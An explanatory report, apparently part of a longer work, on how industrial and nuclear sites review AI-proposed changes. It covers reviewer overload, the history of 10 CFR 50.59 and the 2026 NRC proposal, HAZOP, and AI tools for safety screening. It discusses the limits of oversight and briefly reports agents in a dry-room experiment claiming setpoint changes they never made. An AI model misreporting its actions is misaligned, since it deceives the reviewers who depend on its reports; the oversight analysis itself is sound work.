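Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose that the AI detects scale on the cooling jacket and asks for the high-temperature alarm to sound at 88 instead of 90 °C. This is a modification, so it has to wait. Assume that on any given day there is 1 chance in 1,000 of a disturbance that the earlier alarm would have let the operator stop. The trip normally catches it and fails only one time in a hundred, so a day's delay adds an expected loss of

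0.001 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50.

But if a technician has bypassed the trip that day to test it, the operator has no backup and the figure is $5,000. Adding that to C raises the threshold from 0.05% to 7,000 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 0.18%.

Waiting for review can be dangerous, but the site usually has a better option than skipping the review. The operator can end the test and restore the trip, or lower the target to 75 °C. The site has already approved both actions, and either one removes most of the danger of waiting.

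### Reviewers who approve everything

The more an AI proposes, the less attention each proposal gets. In the dry-room experiment, the safety software refused 25 commands in 14 runs, or about 1.8 a run. If a site had ten such agents, each completing eight runs a day, and sent every refused command to a person, that person would receive

10 × 8 × 25/14 ≈ 143 cases a day.

At half an hour each, they would take 71 hours. Nobody would spend half an hour on each.

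Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the automated system too much, and repeated requests wear down their judgement until they approve by reflex. Over time they may lose the knowledge they would need to disagree. The problem can go unnoticed for a long time before a bad action gets through, because careless approvals look the same as careful ones in the log.

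Sending more cases to review can then make a plant less safe. Suppose that an AI makes 100 proposals that are not clearly routine. Ten have a 1% chance of being harmful, and the other 90 have a 0.01% chance. If the reviewers see only the ten and catch 80% of the harmful ones, they prevent an expected loss of

10 × 0.01 × 0.8 × $5 million = $400,000.

If they see all 100 and, being overloaded, catch only 10%, they prevent

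(10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.0001) × 0.1 × $5 million = $54,500,

and the reviews cost ten times as much. A rule to escalate every doubt can therefore defeat its own purpose, and engineers should keep using the results of reviews to widen approved ranges and so reduce the number of doubtful cases.

When overloaded reviewers raise the threshold for review, the site can refuse an action that falls below it instead of letting the AI act alone. If the proposed improvement is worth $10,000 in total, acting without review makes sense only when p × $5 million is less than that, so p must be below 0.2%. A proposal with a 0.3% chance of harm is not risky enough to justify an overloaded reviewer's time, but it is too risky to carry out unreviewed for a $10,000 benefit. The checker should drop it or hold it until the reviewers have time.

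Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. The site tracks measures such as how long requests have been waiting, how long each case takes to review and how often reviewers overrule the system. When the load exceeds the limit, the site has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For the reactor, the checker could allow the AI three open requests at a time and merge repeated ones. An engineer could probably have dealt with all the refused chilled-water commands in the dry-room runs with one answer.

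They also recommend testing reviewers by inserting known errors among the real cases, which makes r the easiest of the four quantities to measure. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20 inserted errors, the best estimate of r is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert. On a physical plant, the checker must block an inserted error even if the reviewer approves it.

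These recommendations are for software agents in organisations, and Reid and colleagues do not report how well they work. The mechanisms are general human ones, so they probably apply to plant engineers too, but the numbers may differ between an engineer who reviews three modifications a week and walks past the equipment every day and someone who clicks through 143 requests on a screen.

The evidence from nuclear plants is more encouraging but indirect. In 1997 the NRC's staff reported concerns about only a small subset of the situations that plants had evaluated under 10 CFR 50.59. Inspections had also found that evaluations improved after plants began using a 1989 industry guide. This suggests that review can work well when people have a method and enough time. However, the evidence doesn't show what share of bad proposals reviewers catch, and the proposals weren't generated by an AI.

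### How the US nuclear rule changed its threshold

The history of 10 CFR 50.59 is largely an argument about how much doubt should trigger a review by the regulator, which is expensive because it requires applying for a licence amendment.

Before 1999, a plant needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if, among other things, the probability of an accident or equipment malfunction "may be increased". According to the NRC's 1997 paper, the staff applied this even when it was uncertain whether the probability had increased. Industry guidance also allowed some increases in radiation doses above the figures in the safety report, but the staff said the rule allowed none and that plants following the guidance could face enforcement.

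The staff had recent reason for concern. In 1995, the agency had recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been running refuelling outages in a way that its safety analysis didn't cover, and people began to question a system that let plants approve their own changes. Yet in the same paper, the staff conceded that the strict reading didn't account for how much risk was at stake, and that applying for an amendment could be burdensome for a change with little safety significance. They suggested allowing negligible increases.

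In March 1998 the agency's commissioners went a little further and told the staff to allow "minimal" increases, specifying that minimal meant more than negligible. According to the NRC's *Plans for Final Rule* (1999), the staff tried to turn this into a number but could not find a value that made sense for every accident and malfunction, or a way to tell when an increase was too large. They also admitted that an engineer who judges without numbers can't distinguish a minimal increase from a negligible one. The industry's existing test for negligible increases would therefore satisfy the new rule.

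Some commenters wanted plants to use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of many parts to estimate how often a plant would have a serious accident. The NRC's staff thought this would require more fundamental changes. Plants would make the decisions without the agency's review, so the rule might need its own criteria for preserving defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. The rule would also have to work for research reactors and stores of spent fuel.

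Under the NRC's 2001 guidance for inspectors, doubt has a different effect at each of two stages. At the screening stage, a plant that can't rule out an adverse effect must do a full written evaluation. At the next stage, the change goes to the regulator only if there is a "discernible, attributable increase" in the frequency of an accident, or some reason to conclude that a malfunction has become more likely, so doubt alone isn't enough.

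The formula supports this arrangement, because a cheap review needs less doubt to justify it than an expensive one. An industrial site could do the same with its AI. If an engineer on shift can take a first look for $100 and would catch 80% of harmful changes, that look is worthwhile when p is above

100 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000,000) = 0.0025%.

The checker can therefore escalate freely to that engineer, who should have a specific reason before asking a committee to meet. The engineer has to actually check the case, even if quickly, and in five minutes probably catches less than 80%.

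### The 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed to allow the kind of risk calculation that its staff had left out in 1999. The change is one of 17 measures in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal follows a May 2025 presidential order for the agency to revise its regulations wholesale.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two proposed changes to 10 CFR 50.59. First, a plant could choose to supplement its existing safety analysis with a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. Second, a plant could change some of the calculation methods described in its safety report without asking the NRC first, if it used an NRC-approved programme for checking such methods and measuring their uncertainty. At present, a plant may need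 a licence amendment to adopt a more accurate method simply because it differs from the old one. The second change resembles the FDA's plans for medical AI, because the regulator would approve the procedure for checking new models rather than approve each model itself.

The proposal also includes the number that the staff couldn't find in 1999. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the ACRS, the NRC's expert advisory committee, gives the limits.

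| Measure | Largest increase from one change | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of damage to the reactor core | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Frequency of a large, early release of radioactive material | 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻⁵ a year |

The first increase is equivalent to one extra accident in two million years. The limit on the total matters because small changes add up. If a plant starts with a core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, it could make

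(10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 160

changes, each just below the limit, before it reached the total. It would then be five times as likely to have such an accident as when it started. The plant would also have to keep adequate defence in depth and safety margins throughout, so the numbers alone would not be enough.

Supporters say the rules have become too cautious. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the package removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" and will speed up the safe deployment of reactors. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), officials said the whole package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. ACRS, which supports the package at a high level, says risk assessments are much more mature than they were when the NRC first applied the rule.

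The committee also warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities, and that the breadth and speed of the work could leave contradictions between the new rules. On 10 CFR 50.59 itself, it notes that relying directly on a risk assessment raises questions about the assessment's quality and uncertainty, and about what happens when a plant updates it.

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), eleven state attorneys general ask the NRC to withdraw the whole package. They argue that 45 days was too short for the public to comment on such a complicated proposal, particularly when three related proposals came out within two weeks. The NRC had extended the comment period from 60 days to 120 for a reactor rule it proposed in 2024. The attorneys general also object to a narrower definition of "construction" that would let companies build more of a plant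 before any review. Illinois, which has 11 operating reactors, says it supports modernisation but not weaker independent oversight.

The NRC's workload could be an argument for either side. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff faster than usual. At a congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the most senior and experienced people were leaving, and that the rest could eventually be asked to do more than they can. With fewer minor amendments to process, the remaining staff could spend longer on the important ones. But if plants approve more changes themselves, the agency also needs experienced people to inspect those decisions afterwards.

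The case for using risk numbers seems good for pumps and valves, where plants have decades of failure data, but much weaker for a new AI controller. To claim that an AI adds less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the risk of core damage, an analyst must estimate how often the AI will send a harmful command and how often the other protections will then fail. The second estimate may be well supported, but the first would be close to a guess for a model with six months of service. The final result would still look as precise as the one for a pump.

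The proposal is not yet law, and plants have to use the existing version of 10 CFR 50.59 until a final rule takes effect. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, the comment period closed on 31 August and the NRC expects to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027.

### Holding a change without freezing the plant

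When a system escalates a change, the plant may keep running while the change waits for review. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe software checkpoints where execution pauses until a person gives permission. Pausing is fine for a program that books freight, but a chemical reaction keeps giving off heat while the request awaits review.

When the checker holds a request for 87 °C, the basic controller continues to adjust the cooling valve to keep the temperature at 80 °C, and the AI can still make routine adjustments. Freezing the valve would be a serious mistake, because the next disturbance in the feed would push the temperature up with nothing to correct it.

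The plant can keep running like this while its approved limits are valid, but sometimes the doubt is about the limits themselves. If the AI's request for a lower maximum includes evidence that the cooling system has lost half its capacity, the operator can no longer rely on the old range, and continuing at 80 °C is the risky choice. The operator should then take the plant to a safe state by the approved procedure and keep the reactor shut down during the review.

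The NRC's staff made a similar distinction in 1997. A running plant that discovered a condition needing the agency's approval would not normally have to shut down, provided that all the necessary equipment could still do its job and the plant applied for a license amendment within days. But if the plant was already shut down, it could not start up again until it had fixed the condition or obtained approval. A startup can be postponed, whereas shutting down a running plant abruptly has hazards of its own.

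Changes with several steps need more care because the plant may not be able to wait safely between steps. Suppose the AI proposes to move the reactor to a different cooling circuit by closing one valve and opening another. If the checker allows the first step and escalates the second, the reactor has no cooling while the reviewer reads the request. The checker should treat the sequence as a single proposal, or allow a pause only at points where engineers have confirmed that the plant can safely wait. The NRC's 2001 guidance applies the same reasoning to construction work. If a plant has installed new equipment but not yet connected it, it must also review that intermediate state.

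A plant also cannot wait indefinitely with a known fault. In the NRC staff's view, a plant that fails to repair a degraded condition at the first available opportunity has made "a de facto change to the facility", which it must then evaluate like any other change. A request in the checker's queue should therefore have a deadline and a named person responsible for it. If the deadline passes without an answer, the change remains unapproved and the request goes to someone more senior, who must also decide whether the plant can keep running without the change.

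## What the human review consists of

Suppose the AI on the hypothetical reactor asks people to raise its maximum target temperature from 85 to 88 °C. The target stays within the old range while they consider the request. In a flowchart from Sandia National Laboratories, the review begins with a written request and a decision about how much study the change needs. A team then studies the risks, and someone authorises the change. The site makes the change, updates its documents, trains its staff and checks that the plant is ready before restarting it.

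### What the AI should hand over

Paragraph (l)(2) of OSHA's rule, which Sandia National Laboratories quotes in the same slides, lists five things that a site's procedure must address before any change:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period needed for the change
- the authorisation requirements

An AI can draft answers to the first four questions, but the site has to settle the fifth. The reviewers also need information that a human engineer would normally mention in conversation.

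| What the reviewer needs | The reactor AI's request |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Raise the maximum for TC-101.SP from 85 to 88 °C, permanently |
| Reason | A better yield, worth about $400 a day |
| Rule that stopped it | The AI may not write its own maximum, and the operating procedures stop at 85 °C |
| Functions affected | Spare cooling, and the operator's time before the trip |
| Evidence | A year of yield data, and a calculation that the reaction would use 87% of the cooling at 88 °C with a catalyst dose of 0.85 |
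| Gaps in the evidence | No operating data above 85 °C, and no data on the vessel's lining |
| Alternative within approved limits | Stay at 85 °C with a longer reaction time, for about half the gain |
| How to reverse it | Lower the target to 85 °C and restore the old maximum; extra wear on the lining is permanent |

The evidence should link to the plant's own records. The agents in the dry-room experiment reported setpoint changes they had never made, and a reviewer who saw only their summaries would have believed them.

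Under Sandia's flowchart, anyone can propose a change, and there is no obvious reason to exclude an AI. But a named engineer should take responsibility for the request, because someone has to make sure the reviewers' questions get answered.

### Choosing the reviewers and the depth

The request is clearly a modification, since it would make the operating procedures wrong. The next step is to decide who needs to review it. AIChE describes a management-of-change review as the sum of many separate reviews by specialists in areas such as piping, corrosion, instruments and automation. Most small changes need only a few of these, but a review won't happen if nobody identifies the need for it. Because the need for a process-safety review may not be obvious, AIChE recommends that a process-safety specialist sign off the decision on whether the change needs one.

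The request to change the reactor needs a process engineer to check the cooling, an automation engineer to check the limits in the software, and someone from operations. It also needs a corrosion specialist, who would have been easy to forget if the AI had not reported that it had no data on the lining.

British nuclear sites base the depth of a review on the harm a proposal could do if it went wrong. Their licences include a condition on modifications and experiments, and *Licence Condition 22*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, describes four categories that a site might use. Category 1/A is for proposals that could substantially increase radiological risk "if poorly conceived or executed", and category 4/D is for those that couldn't affect nuclear safety even if done badly. A site should normally choose the category by assuming that no safety system works. It may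 assume limited protection from a proven safety system, but only if the modification clearly doesn't affect that system.

By this method, a three-degree change to the reactor's target temperature belongs in the top category. Without the alarm and the trip, a mistake at 88 °C could end in a runaway. The site also can't take credit for the alarm, because the new target would be only 2 degrees below it.

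ONR also tells inspectors to check that sites have not inappropriately split a high-category modification into smaller ones. Three requests for a one-degree change should get the same review as one request for a three-degree change.

### Working through "more temperature"

The team might use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The study leader takes one part of the plant at a time and combines a property, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation from how the plant should run, such as "no flow" in the cooling jacket or "more temperature" in the reactor. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen, what already protects the plant and whether that protection is enough.

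For "more temperature", with the target at 88 °C and the catalyst dose at 0.85, the record might look like this.

| Cause | Consequence | Existing protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the dose to the standard 1.0 | The reaction uses 102% of the cooling, so the temperature keeps rising | Alarm and trip | Limit the dose to 0.85 whenever the target is above 85 °C |
| A normal surge in the feed adds 2 °C | The alarm sounds at every surge, and operators may start to ignore it | Basic controller | Reduce the proposed maximum to 87 °C |
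| One cooling pump stops | The temperature reaches the trip about 20% sooner than it would from 85 °C with the standard dose | Procedure for stopping the catalyst feed; trip | Reduce the proposed maximum to 87 °C |
| The controller's sensor reads 2 °C low | The true temperature is 90 °C while the controller shows 88 °C | Separate sensors for the alarm and trip | Return the target to 85 °C if the sensors disagree by more than 1 °C |

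The first row reveals a fault in the request. The AI's calculation was correct for the dose it intended to use:

0.85 × 2^0.8 ÷ (1.5 × 68/60) ≈ 87%.

But the new maximum would also apply at the standard dose, where the result is

1.0 × 2^0.8 ÷ (1.5 × 68/60) ≈ 102%.

The permission would have applied to a whole range, but the evidence covered only one point. A reviewer who checked only the AI's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

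At 87 °C with 0.85 of the standard dose, the reaction uses 82% of the cooling, and a normal surge peaks a degree below the alarm. If a pump stops, the temperature takes slightly longer to reach the trip than it would from the hottest conditions the site allows today. The reaction runs nearly as fast as it does at 85 °C with the full standard dose, since 0.85 × 2^0.7 ≈ 1.38 and 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

The corrosion specialist looks at the lining separately. If the site limits running above 82 °C to 876 hours a year, as in the earlier example, the lining should last at least

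2 ÷ (0.16 × (0.9 × 2^0.2 + 0.1 × 2^0.7)) ≈ 10.4 years,

which is just longer than the ten years before its planned replacement. At 87 °C all year it would last 7.7 years. The limit on hours therefore has to stay, and the improvement is worth at most $400 × 36.5 = $14,600 a year. That is still enough to pay for a modest review, but the AI's "$400 a day" made it sound about ten times as valuable.

The results of a HAZOP depend heavily on who takes part, and the team usually examines deviations one at a time. A team could accept "more temperature" and "more catalyst" separately and miss the combination. This team noticed it because somebody listed the catalyst dose as a cause of high temperature.

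### Who authorises the change

| Site | Who studies the proposal | Who can approve it | When an outside body must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plant | A team from several disciplines | A line manager | Not under OSHA's rule |
| US nuclear power plant | A qualified screener, then an evaluator if the change screens in | The plant, often after an onsite group has reviewed it | If it needs a licence amendment |
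| US Department of Energy nuclear facility | The contractor that runs it, using a procedure approved by the department | The contractor | If it involves an "unreviewed safety question" |
| UK nuclear site | The site's design authority, with independent challenge | The site, after its safety committee has considered the more significant changes | Usually for category 1/A, and wherever ONR requires it |

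For the chemical reactor, the team recommends 87 °C with the two conditions, and a manager decides. Sandia National Laboratories says an engineering authority with enough knowledge and experience should approve any deviation from the design.

At a US nuclear power plant, the people who screen and evaluate proposed changes must answer the questions in 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC tells its inspectors that most plants' technical specifications also require an onsite group to review modifications that affect safety. It wants plants to evaluate each change separately unless the changes depend on each other, so that a cautious change doesn't obscure the risk of another. Under that approach, the reactor's higher temperature and lower dose could count as a single change only if something forces them to occur together, and an operator's intention to keep the dose low would not be enough.

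The Department of Energy still uses the term "unreviewed safety question", which the NRC dropped from its own rule in 1999. FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* gives the text of the department's rule, 10 CFR 830.203, as of January 2025. The rule covers changes to a facility or procedures described in the safety analysis, and tests that the analysis doesn't describe. If a contractor determines that an action involves an unreviewed safety question, it must get the department's approval before taking the action. The department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) revised the process, partly to make it more efficient.

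The rule also applies when nobody has proposed a change but the safety analysis may be inadequate. Suppose the reactor team discovered that the present 85 °C maximum had been set on the assumption that the cooling jacket was clean. A contractor in that position would have to put the facility in a safe condition, notify the department, evaluate the problem, and submit the evaluation before lifting any restrictions. This is a good rule for a chemical plant to copy, because a review of a new limit is often the first time in years that anyone looks closely at the old one.

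The British condition defines a modification more broadly than OSHA does. According to ONR, the term includes any replacement or repair, with no exception for replacement in kind. Fitting a new gasket identical to the old one is still a modification, though presumably one in the lowest category. The site's procedure must also divide a modification into stages where appropriate. The regulator can require the site to get consent before starting or moving to the next stage, and can order the site to stop.

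### Why the proposer can't approve its own change

In all four arrangements, somebody other than the proposer has to agree to an important change. The reactor's request needs a separate reviewer because the AI checked the dose it planned to use, and would probably have started from the same plan if it had reviewed its own work. It also has an incentive to approve, because it optimises yield.

An engineer with a deadline has much the same problems. In AIChE's scheme, the engineer leading a project makes sure all the reviews take place, but specialists carry out the technical ones. AIChE says this also helps engineers whose colleagues press them to rush a change. It counts slowing changes down as one of the purposes of management of change, because some necessary reviews would not happen otherwise.

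The proposer usually understands the proposal best, so excluding the AI completely from the review would waste that knowledge. The AI can answer questions and rerun its calculations with a dose the reviewers choose, but it shouldn't decide which questions matter or when the answers are good enough.

### From approval to close-out

The manager approves a maximum of 87 °C for a 90-day trial, with the limits on dose and hours. OSHA's rule requires the site to inform and train affected employees before it starts up the changed part of the process. According to Sandia National Laboratories, this includes maintenance staff and contractors whose jobs will change, and the site should check that people have understood the training. The reactor's operators need to know that 87 °C is acceptable only with a low catalyst dose, and what to do if the dose drifts upwards.

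The site should do the remaining work in order, updating the procedures and training the staff first, then changing the setpoint limits in the basic controller, and changing the AI's permission list last. Otherwise the AI could move the setpoint to 87 °C while the operators' instructions still ended at 85 °C. If the site reverses the change, it should restore the old permission list first.

Some documents are easy to miss, such as the site's test for new tuning constants. That test might require the temperature to stay below 87 °C during a surge. A target of 87 °C would fail it before the surge began, so engineers would need to write a new test. ONR also expects a site to keep a register of current and planned modifications, to prevent conflicting ones from going ahead together. The reactor's engineers should be able to see from the register whether maintenance staff plan to replace a cooling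 pump during the trial.

A pre-startup safety review is a final check before the changed process runs. A knowledgeable team confirms that the equipment matches its specification, the procedures are ready and the training is complete. Sandia says that changes with no physical component may not need one. This change affects only software and procedures, but a quick test of the checker while it is disconnected from the plant would still be worthwhile.

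| Test command | Condition | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Target to 87 °C | Dose is 0.85 | Carry out |
| Target to 87.1 °C | Dose is 0.85 | Escalate |
| Target to 87 °C | Dose is 0.86 | Escalate |
| Dose to 1.0 | Target is already 87 °C | Escalate |
| Target to 86 °C | Dose reading is missing | Escalate |

The fourth test is probably the most likely to fail, because a programmer may check the dose when the temperature changes but forget to check the temperature when the dose changes. Raising the dose to 1.0 at 87 °C would increase the cooling in use from 82% to 97%.

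Once the trial begins, somebody has to compare the plant's behavior with the predictions. If the flow and warming of the jacket water show that the reaction is using 92% of the cooling instead of the predicted 82%, the study was wrong and the target should go back to 85 °C. If the yield doesn't improve, there is no reason to keep even a safe change.

The review ends when the documents, training and permission list all match the plant and the site formally closes the file. ONR suggests that inspectors count modifications where the work is finished but the file is still open, since a large number may indicate wider problems in training or management. For the reactor, an open file on day 91 could mean that the AI still has permission to use 87 °C after the approval has expired.

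### AI that drafts and checks reviews

Much of this work involves finding documents and writing about them, so companies have begun to use AI for it, particularly in the nuclear industry. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the utility consultancy ScottMadden, counts more than 60 AI deployments of all kinds at US nuclear operators. About 60% are in active use but have no measured operating benefit. In August 2026, Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reported that Atomic Canyon, which makes AI for nuclear plants, was about to offer a generative-AI tool across the industry. Its chief executive said the purpose was to help workers do more, "not ever replace them".

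Nuclearn, another supplier, says its products are in use at more than 65 reactors. In the slides *Automating 50.59s with AI*, its chief executive, Fox, estimates that for each full evaluation a plant does about ten screenings and 100 applicability determinations, which decide whether the rule applies. He calls AI "deployable today" for both, and says using it for full evaluations is possible but difficult because they need calculations and knowledge that may not be in any document. The slides give no accuracy figures.

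They do include a debatable example of a mistake. When asked for a screening, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, answered with four questions, and Fox counts this as wrong because the industry's guide has only two. But the model's questions match the NRC's inspection guidance fairly well, which covers design functions, methods of performing or controlling them, methods of evaluation, and tests. Even specialists may disagree about whether an AI's screening is correct, so its accuracy is difficult to measure.

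Nuclearn's own system breaks one applicability determination into more than 80 separate requests to a language model. If each answer were right 99% of the time, and one wrong answer were enough to spoil the result, the share of correct determinations would be only

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%.

This is too pessimistic, because some of the requests check the others. Still, a system with that many steps needs a test of its final answers.

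The best measurements come from *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study. It tested how well language models understood documents about increasing a reactor's power, and whether they could draft applications for licence amendments. The leading models took about 8 minutes per question and answered up to 100% correctly, but slight changes to a prompt's wording could produce wrong answers. On a separate set of 450 questions, none of the smaller or older models scored above 60%.

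These results don't show how often an AI screens a change correctly, because they come from a different task. They are also a year old, and newer models may do better. The 8 minutes hardly matter in a review that takes days, but the sensitivity to wording is a concern. One precaution is to ask each question in several ways and send it to an engineer if the answers differ, though this won't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

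In September 2025, no standard test existed for comparing such products, and Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had agreed to develop one, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). In July 2026, the laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) still listed systematic validation among the next steps for AI that helps write safety analyses.

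A site can run its own test in the meantime. The most dangerous error is to screen out a proposal that needed a full evaluation, because no one may look at it again. To be 95% confident that an AI makes this error less than 1% of the time, the site needs about

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300

proposals that did need an evaluation, with no misses. At Fox's ratio of ten screenings to one evaluation, that means going through about 3,000 past screenings. A large operator might have that many. Until it has done the test, an AI should be able to send a proposal to full evaluation but not to screen one out without an engineer's agreement.

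### Speed against independence

AI could also help the regulator's staff. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that an applicant's AI agents exchange questions and answers directly with the regulator's agents, while people make the safety-significant decisions. They project the following results for the review of a new reactor design.

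| Arrangement | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Present process, as reconstructed by the researchers | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses its own AI, without a shared protocol | $54–74 million | 21 months |
| The two sides' agents communicate directly | $21–44 million | 15 months |

These are projections, although the researchers based them on 1,236 NRC documents and built a working pilot. Each side using AI separately saves 21 months. Connecting the agents saves only six more, though it accounts for a larger share of the money saved.

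The proposal keeps each side's private files separate, which protects trade secrets and the regulator's internal discussions, but both sides can still make the same mistakes. If they use the same model, or models trained on much the same documents, both may misunderstand a technical term the same way. A shared search system can cause the same problem. Mapes and colleagues found that a model sometimes answered incorrectly because the software had retrieved the wrong document. A second model using the same search would probably read that document too and give the same wrong answer.

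To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an independent engineer catches 80% of the harmful changes that a drafting AI has missed, at $2,000 per review. A second copy of the AI costs only $5 per review, but it catches just 20% because it shares most of the first copy's blind spots. A harmful change costs $5 million, as before.

| Chance that the proposal is harmful | Loss prevented by the engineer | Loss prevented by the second AI |
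|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01% | $400 | $100 |

For the riskier proposal, the engineer is a much better choice than the AI, despite costing 400 times as much. For the other proposal, the engineer's review costs more than it saves, while the AI's check is still worth $5. Cheap AI checks therefore make the most sense for proposals that would otherwise get no review, and as an addition to human review where the risk is higher.

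The engineer's 80% also depends on how the site uses the AI. A reviewer who first reads a fluent draft that finds no problem may look less hard for one. For the reactor, the reviewers could list the causes of "more temperature" before opening the AI's analysis, then compare the two lists. This takes perhaps an extra hour, and each list may include causes missing from the other. A model from a different developer, working from documents that an engineer selected, would be a better second checker than a copy of the first model, but the site would have to measure how much better.

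In FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, says the agency wants technical reviewers to find information faster without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions. Finding information is a sensible first use of AI because a reviewer can open the document and check. An AI's conclusion that a change has no adverse effect is much harder to check, since the reviewer would have to repeat most of the analysis.
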